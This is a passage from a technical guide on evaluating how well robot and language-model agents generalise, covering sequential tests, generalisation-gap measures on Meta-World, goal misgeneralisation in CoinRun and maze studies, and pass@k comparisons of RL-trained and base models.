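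The study's main gap is that it does not measure how much a new training run would change the results. Its intervals apply only to the particular policies it trained. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, a fine-tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 trials, and in 89 trials the robot never left its starting pose. Training that policy again would help show whether the method fails on this task or one run went wrong.

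### Stop testing when the answer is clear

The Toyota team fixed the number of trials in advance. Running an ordinary significance test after every trial and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false positives, because each test adds another chance of one. Sequential tests account for this repeated checking. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sequential test called N-SCORE that works with success, partial credit or return, as long as the scores lie between fixed limits.

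The test keeps a running measure of evidence, $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with scores $r_0$ for the old policy and $r_1$ for the new one, both rescaled to between 0 and 1, it updates

$$X \leftarrow X \cdot \left[1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\right]$$

The weight $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1, and the test sets it using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as $X$ reaches 20 and conclude that the new policy is better. With $\xi = 0.5$, each pair of trials in which the new policy succeeds and the other fails multiplies $X$ by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row are enough to pass 20. An evaluator who doesn't know which agent will win can run one test in each direction and stop when either reaches 40.

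Graded progress speeds up the decision because fewer pairs are ties. If both robots fail but one completes 80% of the task and the other 20%, a success-or-failure score leaves $X$ unchanged, while a progress score multiplies it by 1.3. Snyder and colleagues applied both kinds of score to ten long tasks from the Toyota study, comparing the fine-tuned policies with the single-task ones:

| Setting | Fixed number of trials | Best sequential test of success | N-SCORE with graded progress |
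|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five real-robot tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Scoring graded progress cut the number of trials by 70% in simulation and 43% on real robots, but it measures something different from success. On an apple-slicing task, N-SCORE detected a difference in progress after 29 trials per policy, while none of the tests of success reached a decision within 50 trials.

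The method also works for returns. Snyder and colleagues used it to compare policies trained by well-known reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated control tasks, and often needed fewer than 50 episodes per policy. But these tests compare trained policies, so quickly finding that one checkpoint is better than another doesn't show which training method is better.

A sequential test that compares training methods would need a new pair of training runs for each pair of trials. If the multi-task agent beat the specialists by 10 points in every pair, $X$ would grow by a factor of at most 1.1 with each pair and would take at least 32 pairs to reach 20. Few laboratories can do that many runs, so sequential testing is mainly useful for saving episodes. The evaluator can use some of the time saved to train more seeds.

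## Turn the scores into a claim about generalisation

An agent that succeeds in 87% of episodes on its training tasks and 36% on held-out tasks can look like the best or the worst of its rivals at generalising, depending on how the evaluator combines the two numbers. Let $S_{\text{train}}$ and $S_{\text{test}}$ be its average success rates on training and held-out tasks, and $S_i$ its success rate on task $i$. There are four common measures:

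| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | $S_{\text{test}}$ | Depends on how hard the held-out tasks are |
| Generalisation gap | $S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{test}}$ | Can be small because the agent learned little |
| Ratio | $S_{\text{test}} / S_{\text{train}}$ | Unstable when the training score is low |
| Tasks solved | number of held-out tasks with $S_i \ge \tau$ | Depends on the threshold $\tau$ |

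The held-out score matters most to a user who wants a robot to cope with new tasks. The gap and the ratio help explain that score. If the training score is high and the held-out score is low, the agent learned skills that didn't carry over to the new tasks. If both are low, it had few skills to carry over.

### Three measures, three winners

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-World*, gave training and held-out scores for three meta-learning methods, averaged over ten seeds. The last two columns follow from their figures:

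| Set | Method | Training | Held-out | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML10 | RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 51.1 points | 0.41 |
| ML10 | MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 12.8 points | 0.71 |
| ML10 | PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 10.2 points | 0.56 |
| ML45 | RL² | 70.0% | 33.3% | 36.7 points | 0.48 |
| ML45 | MAML | 40.7% | 39.9% | 0.8 points | 0.98 |
| ML45 | PEARL | 14.5% | 22.0% | −7.5 points | 1.52 |

On ML10, RL² has the highest held-out score, MAML has the highest ratio and PEARL has the smallest gap. PEARL's gap is small because it succeeds in 23% of training episodes, so it can't lose more than 23 percentage points. An agent that fails every episode on every task has a gap of zero. Choosing the agent with the smallest gap would mean choosing PEARL, which succeeds on held-out tasks about a third as often as RL².

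The ratio partly corrects for a low training score, but it is erratic when the scores are small. An agent that succeeds in 1% of training episodes and 2% of held-out episodes has a ratio of 2, which would be the best in the table.

ML45's held-out tasks may have been easier for PEARL than the average of the 45 training tasks, so its negative gap doesn't mean that it was better at tasks it had never practised. With only five held-out tasks, a difference in difficulty could easily produce a gap of 7.5 points.

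MAML's gap between training and held-out scores fell from 12.8 points on ML10 to 0.8 on ML45. This is not clear evidence that the 35 extra training tasks improved generalisation, because part of the fall came from a lower training score and the two sets hold out different tasks.

These are "average maximum" success rates, apparently the best that each method reached on each task during training, so the held-out scores are probably too high. (The paper's main text also swaps the ML10 held-out scores of MAML and RL², but its table and chart agree with the figures above.)

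### Results since 2025

When McLean and colleagues reran MAML and RL² in 2025, they found no statistically significant difference on the held-out tasks of ML10 or ML45, provided that RL² used the newer rewards. RL²'s small lead on ML10 and MAML's on ML45 in the 2021 table are therefore weak evidence that either method generalises better. MAML's held-out success was also about the same whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 tasks. The study plots only held-out success for these runs, so readers can't calculate the gap or ratio between training and held-out success.

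*Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (Atamuradov, 2025) reports both scores for another run of MAML, along with the success rate on each task. MAML scored 21.0% on training tasks and 13.2% on held-out tasks, both well below the 2021 figures. This run was short, and its episodes lasted at most 150 steps instead of 500, so the lower scores don't show that the earlier ones were wrong.

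The held-out average hides large differences between tasks. MAML succeeded in 42% of episodes at closing a door, 20% at sweeping a puck into a hole, 4% at opening a drawer, and none at pulling a lever or placing a puck on a shelf. It therefore solved two of the five tasks if solving a task means succeeding in at least 20% of episodes, and none if it means succeeding in at least 50%.

The paper lists only eight of ML10's ten training tasks. Those eight scores average 25.4%, but the published average is 21.0%, so it probably includes two more tasks with scores near zero. Using only the eight listed tasks would raise the gap from 7.8 points to 12.2, even though the agent's behaviour would be the same.

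Early in that run, the agent did better on the held-out tasks than on the training tasks. Its training score then kept rising while its held-out score levelled off and declined slightly. A growing gap can therefore reflect progress on the training tasks, losses on the held-out tasks, or both. Plotting the two learning curves separately shows which of these happened.

An imitation-learning study provides a useful contrast. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) introduces a method called DAMI and tests it on new tasks after a small amount of fine-tuning:

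| Method | Set | Training | Held-out | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, 2025 run | ML10 | 21.0% | 13.2% | 7.8 points | 0.63 |
| DAMI | ML10 | 87.2% | 56.8% | 30.4 points | 0.65 |
| DAMI | ML45 | 79.1% | 37.5% | 41.5 points | 0.47 |

On ML10, DAMI's gap is almost four times MAML's, but DAMI succeeds on held-out tasks more than four times as often, and their ratios are nearly the same. DAMI learned from demonstrations and MAML from reward, so the table can't show which method is better, but it does show that the gap can be very misleading.

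Recent reinforcement learning results on held-out kinds of task range from moderate success to almost none. *METTA* reports success rates above 50% on the held-out tasks of ML10 and ML45. Its agent is given the goal's coordinates, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those of agents that must find the goal by trial and error.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an agent that uses experience to estimate which task it faces and adds noise to the estimate so that it explores. With enough noise, the agent kept improving for 25 episodes on ML45's 45 training tasks, but its success rate on the five held-out tasks stayed near zero at every noise level. Longer practice on a task is not enough to solve it if the agent's earlier training hasn't taught it any suitable behaviour to try.

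### Floors and ceilings

Success rates can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a change in the success rule can change the gap without any change in behaviour. Suppose an agent leaves a puck an average of 3 cm from the goal on training tasks and 12 cm from it on held-out tasks. If the distances follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, the share of episodes that end within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

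$$S = 1 - e^{-\varepsilon/m}$$

The agent's scores would then be:

| Tolerance | Training | Held-out | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 15.4% | 4.1% | 11.3 points | 0.27 |
| 2 cm | 48.7% | 15.4% | 33.3 points | 0.32 |
| 5 cm | 81.1% | 34.1% | 47.0 points | 0.42 |
| 20 cm | 99.9% | 81.1% | 18.8 points | 0.81 |
| 50 cm | 100.0% | 98.4% | 1.6 points | 0.98 |

The agent is four times less accurate on held-out tasks in every row, but the gap between its training and held-out scores ranges from 2 points to 47. At 20 cm, the training score has reached its ceiling. A second agent that was three times as accurate on the training tasks would score no higher on them, so the gap would hide how much accuracy it loses on new tasks. At half a centimetre, the held-out score is close to its floor. Once it reaches zero, the gap equals the training score, so an agent that improves on its training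 tasks will appear to generalise worse.

Meta-World's success tolerances vary by task. Yu and colleagues list 2 cm for pressing a coffee machine's button, 5 cm for pushing a puck to a goal, and 12 cm for pushing a box with a stick, which also requires grasping the stick. These distances suit different objects, but part of the gap in scores between two sets of tasks may come from their tolerances.

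Rankings can also hide the fact that some methods never succeed at a task. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranks seven methods by their success on each ML10 held-out task and averages the ranks over training. Without ties, the seven average ranks would add up to 28. For opening a drawer, they add up to only 21.7, and three methods have the same average rank, 4.10. Those three were probably tied throughout training, most likely at zero success. They would rank in the middle even if none of them ever opened the drawer.

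Several checks help to identify floors and ceilings:

- Score an untrained or random agent on the held-out tasks. A 10% success rate means little if random movements also succeed 10% of the time.
- Find out whether the task is learnable at all. Yu and colleagues trained specialists on each of Meta-World's 50 tasks and found that one standard algorithm could learn all of them to some degree, so a zero on a held-out task doesn't mean that the task is impossible.
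- Give the number of test episodes. An agent that fails all 50 could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%.
- Use a tolerance at which neither side is near 0% or 100%.

### What the evaluator held out

Even a precise held-out score supports only a claim about tasks like the ones in the test. A held-out task can have a new goal, scene or object, or be a new kind of task, and success with one kind of novelty doesn't guarantee success with another. In the robot study by Korniak and colleagues, for instance, training on more objects helped with new objects, while training on more scenes helped with new scenes.

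New values of a familiar parameter can also differ in difficulty. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested simulated robots on target speeds and other variations that they hadn't practised. Scores stayed close to those on familiar tasks when the new values lay between the training values, and dropped further when they lay outside. If an agent has practised running at 1 and 3 metres per second, success at 2 is weaker evidence of generalisation than success at 5. Entirely new ML10 and ML45 tasks remained hard for every method in the study.

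*METTA* separates two of these steps by testing agents first on new variations of the training tasks and then on new kinds of task. With both scores, the evaluator can split the gap into two parts:

$$S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{kind}} = (S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{variation}}) + (S_{\text{variation}} - S_{\text{kind}})$$

If the three scores are 85%, 80% and 40%, the agent loses only 5 points when objects and goals move but another 40 when the task is new. Training on more drawer positions would do little to reduce the 40-point loss.

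#### Similarity to the training tasks

ML10's training tasks resemble its held-out tasks by design. This is reasonable, because no agent can learn to open a door quickly if nothing in its experience resembles a door. Yu and colleagues also varied the positions of objects and goals within every task, partly so that different tasks would overlap. From some starting positions, for example, closing a drawer takes almost the same movement as pushing a block.

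The held-out tasks aren't a random sample of what a robot arm might do. A high score on ML10 suggests that an agent can reuse its skills on related tasks, but it's little evidence of whether the agent could tie a knot.

The similarity of two tasks is hard to judge from their names. Atamuradov attributes the agent's 42% success rate on closing a door to its training on opening one. But closing a drawer and opening one are just as closely related, and the agent, which trained on closing a drawer and succeeded in 55% of episodes, succeeded in only 4% when opening one. Another explanation is that closing a door takes little more than a push, which an agent could learn from many tasks, while opening a drawer requires getting hold of the handle and pulling. One could test this by removing the door-opening task from training and measuring the success rate on closing a door again.

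#### Separating novelty from difficulty

The ordinary gap compares different tasks, so it mixes the effect of novelty with any difference in difficulty. An evaluator can separate them by changing which tasks are held out. ML10 has 15 tasks in total, which divide into three groups of five. Three agents, each trained without one of the groups, would give every task a score from an agent that had never practised it and two scores from agents that had. The gap is then

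$$G = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\left(S_i^{\text{practised}} - S_i^{\text{held out}}\right)$$

where $S_i^{\text{practised}}$ is the average of the two scores. Each task is compared with itself, so a hard task no longer widens the gap just by being in the test set. It also means that the result covers 15 held-out tasks instead of five. The cost is three times as many training runs, and the groups need some thought, since holding out both door tasks together is a harder test than holding out one. The current version of Meta-World lets users build their own training and test sets, so the software is no obstacle.

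If rotating the tasks would take too much compute, the claim can still be limited to what was tested. For RL² in 2021, the claim could be that, after a few practice episodes, it succeeded about 36% of the time on five new kinds of task chosen to resemble its training tasks, compared with 87% on the training tasks. Claiming that it "generalises to new manipulation tasks" would be too broad.

### When training can't show which goal the agent learned

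An agent can also have a small gap even though it learned to do something other than what its designers intended. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure generalisation. The agent starts at the far left of a level, must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, and is rewarded only for collecting the coin. The game can generate any number of new levels, so an evaluator can easily test the agent on levels it has never seen.

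In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would instead show a failure of capability.

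#### Two scores for the same behaviour

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. Suppose that the same agent reaches the end of 90% of new levels wherever the coin is (an invented figure). Its scores would be:

| New levels | Reached the end | Got the coin |
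|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 90% | 90% |
| Coin moved | 90% | 59% |

The agent generalises perfectly if success means reaching the end of the level, but it loses 31 points if success means getting the coin. Measuring the score for reaching the end requires letting the level continue after the agent picks up the coin, because the game normally stops there.

A score of 59% might still suggest that the agent wanted the coin most of the time. But the coin often lies on the way, and Armstrong and colleagues found that a policy that just kept moving and jumping to the right collected it in 55.50% of levels. The floor is therefore 55.5%, not zero. Rescaling the scores so that this policy gets 0 and a perfect agent gets 1 gives

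$$\frac{59.13 - 55.50}{100 - 55.50} \approx 0.08$$

Even this small advantage may not mean that the trained agent was seeking the coin. It was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it survived to pass more coins. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was visible behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents hit the coin somewhat more often than this, so it may have had a slight influence on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as having "ignored the coin". This fairly describes what the agent seemed to be aiming for, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the agent rarely collected the coin.

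#### Is "go right" really the agent's goal?

Many goals can fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which supports the view that its goal was to move right.

The agent's critic, by contrast, predicted the highest return when the agent was next to the wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference to its predictions. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so it may be too simple to say that an agent has learned one goal. Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is more probable for a system pursuing a goal than for one following a fixed set of reactions. The test worked in a small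 grid world, but they acknowledge that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

No score on the original levels could show that the agents had learned to collect coins, because their training never distinguished the coin from the end of the level. A more basic objection is that the agents therefore did nothing wrong, since running to the end was a good solution until the test changed the rules. This is a reasonable defence of the learning algorithm, and Langosco and colleagues describe the training as underspecified, but it is not evidence that the agents learned to collect coins.

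#### How much variety is enough?

Small variations in the coin's position during training help CoinRun agents generalise. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in testing.

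Other environments need a larger share of levels in which the intended goal and a substitute require different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied this share while training agents in three kinds of maze. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, agents learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of levels. The threshold was also about 10% in the second maze, and about 1% in the third.

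The training score barely reflects this. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner can fail all of those levels and lose only one percentage point of success in training. An evaluator who saw a training score of 99% would have no reason to worry. Scoring the rare levels separately would reveal the problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that favour levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. These are often the levels where the substitute goal fails. In the cheese maze, all of these methods learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels distinguished it from reaching the corner. They were less reliable when those levels were even rarer. In the most complex maze, one method did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible return poorly.

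#### Testing what an agent prefers

When an agent has trained on several goals, the evaluator can offer it a choice between them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, most on one object and then on another. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes per pair.

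The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a rating for each agent, as in chess, so that the difference between two ratings predicted which object the agent would choose. For pairs not used to calculate the ratings, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents also tended to keep pursuing features of their first goal after training on a second. A high score on the latest task therefore doesn't show that the agent has given up an earlier goal.

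The features an agent follows are harder to predict across studies. The agents in this experiment generally followed an object's shape more than its colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar maze, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. An evaluator has to test which feature an agent uses and can't assume it will be the one a person finds most obvious.

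If a drawer is always in the same place during training, a specialist may learn to pull at that position whether or not there is a handle there. A multi-task agent that finds a door in that place on some episodes has more reason to pay attention to the object. Both could score 95% on the original tasks. To tell them apart, the evaluator can list what never changed in training, such as the drawer's position, colour and direction of opening, and change one of these at a time. For example, the evaluator could put a cupboard where the drawer used to be, with the drawer beside it, and see which one the agent tries to open.

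## Compare language-model agents trained on several environments

An agent built on a language model, like a pretrained robot policy, can do part of most tasks before reinforcement learning begins, because pretraining on text has taught it to write code, look things up and follow instructions. Comparing a multi-environment agent with specialists therefore also requires evaluating the base model they all started from.

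The agent acts by writing text, such as a database query or a command to click on a web page, and the environment returns the result as more text. Each environment is one task but contains many problems, such as particular products to buy. A checker, which is an automatic test of success, gives the reward. In the most common training method, GRPO, the model makes $G$ attempts at the same problem, and attempt $j$ with reward $r_j$ gets the advantage

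$$A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

Some versions also divide by the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### The base model as a third comparison

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRL*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on five environments together: a household text game (ALFWorld), a database, a knowledge graph, a Linux command line and an online shop (WebShop). They also trained a specialist for each environment and tested every agent on all five. The success rates below are averages over four repeats, and the rows for "own specialist" and "other four specialists" follow from their figures:

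| Agent | ALFWorld | Database | Knowledge graph | Command line | WebShop | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.7% | 48.4% | 35.3% | 26.0% | 17.6% | 27.2% |
| Own specialist | 89.7% | 73.9% | 72.2% | 39.8% | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| Best of the five specialists | 89.7% | 73.9% | 72.2% | 43.1% | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| Other four specialists, average | 2.6% | 55.9% | 26.1% | 39.3% | 18.4% | 28.5% |
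| Multi-environment agent | 91.5% | 72.2% | 72.8% | 43.6% | 58.5% | 67.7% |

Zhang and colleagues compare their multi-environment agent with the best of the five specialists in each environment, and the two are almost tied. On the command line, however, the best specialist was the one trained on the database. Compared with each environment's own specialist, the multi-environment agent leads by half a point. Neither difference means much. The commercial models in the study also have four repeats, so these are apparently repeated tests of one trained model, not separate training runs.

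Each environment supplied about a fifth of the samples in joint training. If each specialist trained on as many samples as the multi-environment agent did in total, the tie is a good result for the multi-environment agent, because it had only about a fifth as many samples from each environment.

On command-line tasks, the command-line specialist scored 13.8 points higher than the base model, but the WebShop specialist scored 14.1 points higher without any command-line training. Much of the gain therefore probably came from a more general skill, such as writing valid tool calls. A smaller model in the study couldn't produce valid calls in ALFWorld until the researchers showed it an example.

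On ALFWorld and the knowledge graph, all four specialists trained on other environments did worse than the base model, so their training had reduced the ability they started with.

The base model's score depends on how the evaluator sets up the test. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.6% on ALFWorld, three times the score of a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family in *AgentRL*. The tests weren't identical, and a likely reason for the difference is that *AgentRL* required actions in a function-call format. An evaluator can test the base model with and without a worked example to estimate how much of the gain from training comes from just learning the format.

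All the agents also need the same instructions, tools and time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) varied these for coding agents on four scientific tasks. The information in the prompt affected the score more than the time limit or model size did. About 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration.

### Held out from what?

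The two kinds of held-out test also exist for language-model agents. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) calls a test on new problems in a familiar environment "in-domain" and a test in an unseen environment "cross-domain". Xi and colleagues trained each agent on one of five environments and tested it on all five. Their 7-billion-parameter agents improved on the base model by an average of 41 points in the training environment, but by only 3.4 points in the other four.

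That small average includes large changes in both directions. Training on a search environment raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both environments require good search queries. Training on BabyAI, a grid world, lowered it to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on the list.

*AgentRL* includes a test on an unseen benchmark, BFCL-v3, which measures how well models call functions. The 32-billion-parameter agent scored 61.4, compared with 59.9 for its base model. It gained 3.0 points on problems that take several turns, and its gains on the rest were close to zero or slightly positive. On the five training environments, the same agent improved from 37.2% to 70.4%. The BFCL-v3 test didn't include agents trained on a single environment, so it doesn't show whether training on five environments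 prepares an agent better than training on one.

An environment held out from reinforcement learning can still be familiar to an agent, because the pretraining data may have included its documentation or even solutions to its problems. Every agent with the same base model shares this advantage, so their scores remain comparable. But a high score is then weak evidence that an agent can handle an environment that appeared in neither stage of training.

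Labelling a benchmark "out-of-distribution" doesn't show whether pretraining covered it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, counted a mathematics benchmark as in-distribution if each of three specialists scored above 97% of the base model's score on it, and as out-of-distribution otherwise. They acknowledge this limitation of their labels. The rule also makes specialists likely to appear to forget on out-of-distribution benchmarks, because a benchmark gets that label only if at least one specialist did worse than the base model on it.

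Testing on problems written after the model's release is more reliable. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, tested models released in 2025 on the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Pretraining can't have included those problems, although it surely included similar ones.

### Joint training against specialists

Some laboratories train specialists first and then combine them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. A single model then learns from all of them by on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own attempts and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the expert's. Merging the experts takes less compute, since it only combines their parameter changes.

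Two studies from 2026 compare these methods with joint reinforcement learning on five areas: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) uses nine benchmarks and Wu and colleagues use eight. The average scores were:

| Study and model | Before reinforcement learning | Specialists, each in its own area | Joint training | Merged | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
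| *To Mix or To Merge*, 4 billion parameters | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, 4 billion | 57.0 | 63.9 | 62.3 | 63.7 | 63.3 |
| Wu and colleagues, 8 billion | 42.0 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 53.7 | 53.2 |

In both studies, the specialists had the advantage of more total training than the joint model. In *To Mix or To Merge*, each specialist trained for 400 steps, or 2,000 in total, while the joint model trained for 1,000. The joint model used 58.3% as many processor hours as training and distilling the specialists. When the total number of steps was equal, with five specialist runs of 200 steps and one joint run of 1,000, joint training was 4.15 points better on average. Wu and colleagues used 58% to 67% as many processor hours for joint training as for the five specialists.

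The "before" column has to show scores for the model from which reinforcement learning started. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the pretrained model averaged 16.8, and supervised training on 14 million examples raised this to 48.0. Joint reinforcement learning then added 13 points, which would look like a gain of 44 if the column showed the pretrained model's score.

Although the averages are similar, results differ widely between areas. In the larger model of Wu and colleagues, joint training beat the mathematics specialist by about 7 points on AIME with fewer mathematics prompts (25,800 against 38,400), which is strong evidence that training in other areas helped. In the smaller model, joint training trailed the instruction-following specialist by 9.2 points on one benchmark. Only 19% of the joint training data was for instruction following, and the jointly trained model and the specialist learned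 at about the same rate per instruction-following prompt, so the shortfall seems to come mostly from less practice rather than from interference.

Joint training can also weaken abilities that these benchmarks don't measure. *To Mix or To Merge* tested how well each model could judge its own written reasoning. The joint model's average score was 58.1, compared with 83.3 before reinforcement learning and 81.0 for the distilled model.

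#### How much of the specialist's gain survives

Distilled models are often scored as a percentage of their teacher's score, which can be flattering. Suppose the base model scores 85, the teacher 90 and the distilled model 87. The distilled model has 97% of the teacher's score but only 40% of its gain:

$$\frac{S_{\text{distilled}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{teacher}} - S_{\text{base}}} = \frac{87 - 85}{90 - 85} = 0.4$$

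Wang and colleagues used this second measure in a controlled experiment with synthetic arithmetic problems. The distilled model kept 93% to 96% of the teacher's gain on problems of the same length as those in its reinforcement learning data, but only 76% to 86% on longer ones.

In tests on real benchmarks, distilled models reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' in-distribution scores but fell 2% to 16% below the base model on out-of-distribution benchmarks. The choice of those benchmarks makes this weaker evidence of forgetting. The result with a larger outside model as the teacher is more convincing, because that teacher generally outperformed the base model on the same benchmarks, but its student still scored 3.7% below the base model.

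### One attempt, any attempt or every attempt

A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so two agents with the same average success rate can be very different to use. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an agent solves problem $i$ in one attempt, and suppose that attempts are independent. For $N$ problems, the three common measures are:

| Measure | Formula | What counts |
|---|---|---|
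| pass@1 | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i$ | Success on a single attempt |
| pass@$k$ | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$ | At least one success in $k$ attempts |
| All-$k$ rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^k$ | Success on all $k$ attempts |

Suppose agent A solves every problem half the time, while agent B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With $k = 4$, A fails all four attempts with probability $0.5^4 = 6.25\%$ and succeeds in all four with the same probability:

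| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | All-4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Agent A is better for writing code when good tests can pick out the working version. Agent B is better for making bookings, provided the user knows which kinds of booking it can handle. A multi-environment agent and a specialist can differ in the same way even when their pass@1 scores are equal.

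The evaluator doesn't know $p_i$ and has to estimate it. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a problem, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, use the standard unbiased estimate of pass@$k$:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The pass@$k$ estimate is the probability that $k$ of the recorded attempts, drawn at random, include a success. With 2 successes in 8 attempts, the estimate of pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 = 79\%$. For $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the matching estimate for the all-$k$ rate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which is zero in this example because there are fewer than four successes.

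### Does reinforcement learning add ability or only reliability?

If training raises pass@1 but the base model catches up when both get many attempts, training has mostly made the agent more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better with one attempt in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% with 128 attempts. They conclude that training makes solutions the base model already produces more likely and can make rare ones disappear.

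Later work supports much of this. Wu and colleagues found that their joint, merged and distilled models all beat the base model on AIME with one attempt, but that none was distinguishable from it with 32 attempts. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training had apparently made 29 school-level problems solvable, but the base model solved all of them when it had 64 attempts at each.

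In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from and found that some of the released models' gain came from finishing within the token limit. The starting models closed most of that gap when they had more tokens. An evaluator who sets a tight limit could easily mistake shorter answers for better reasoning.

Others have found gains that persist when agents get many attempts. Zhai and colleagues trained an agent to answer questions by searching. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model solved 77. They conclude that training expanded what the agent could do, but the evidence is thin. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base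 model solved. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On a mathematics test that the training didn't cover, the trained agent gained three questions and lost three.

The base model may also be able to solve some of the problems it failed, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

*AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to write formal specifications for programs, and its results are much harder to attribute to chance. With up to 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, while the starting model solved 1 that the trained model did not. However, the trained model's lead shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a controlled study, the trained model could reliably solve hard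 held-out problems within 16 attempts, although the base model had practically no chance of producing a complete solution even with 1,024.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves sub-skills until the model can combine them into solutions it couldn't produce before. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and training raises the success rate of each from 60% to 90%. The chance of solving the whole problem rises from 0.004% to 12%. The base model would probably fail 1,000 times in a row, while the trained model would succeed about once in eight attempts. One could describe this as greater reliability at each step or as a new ability to solve the problem, but the second description is more useful to a user.

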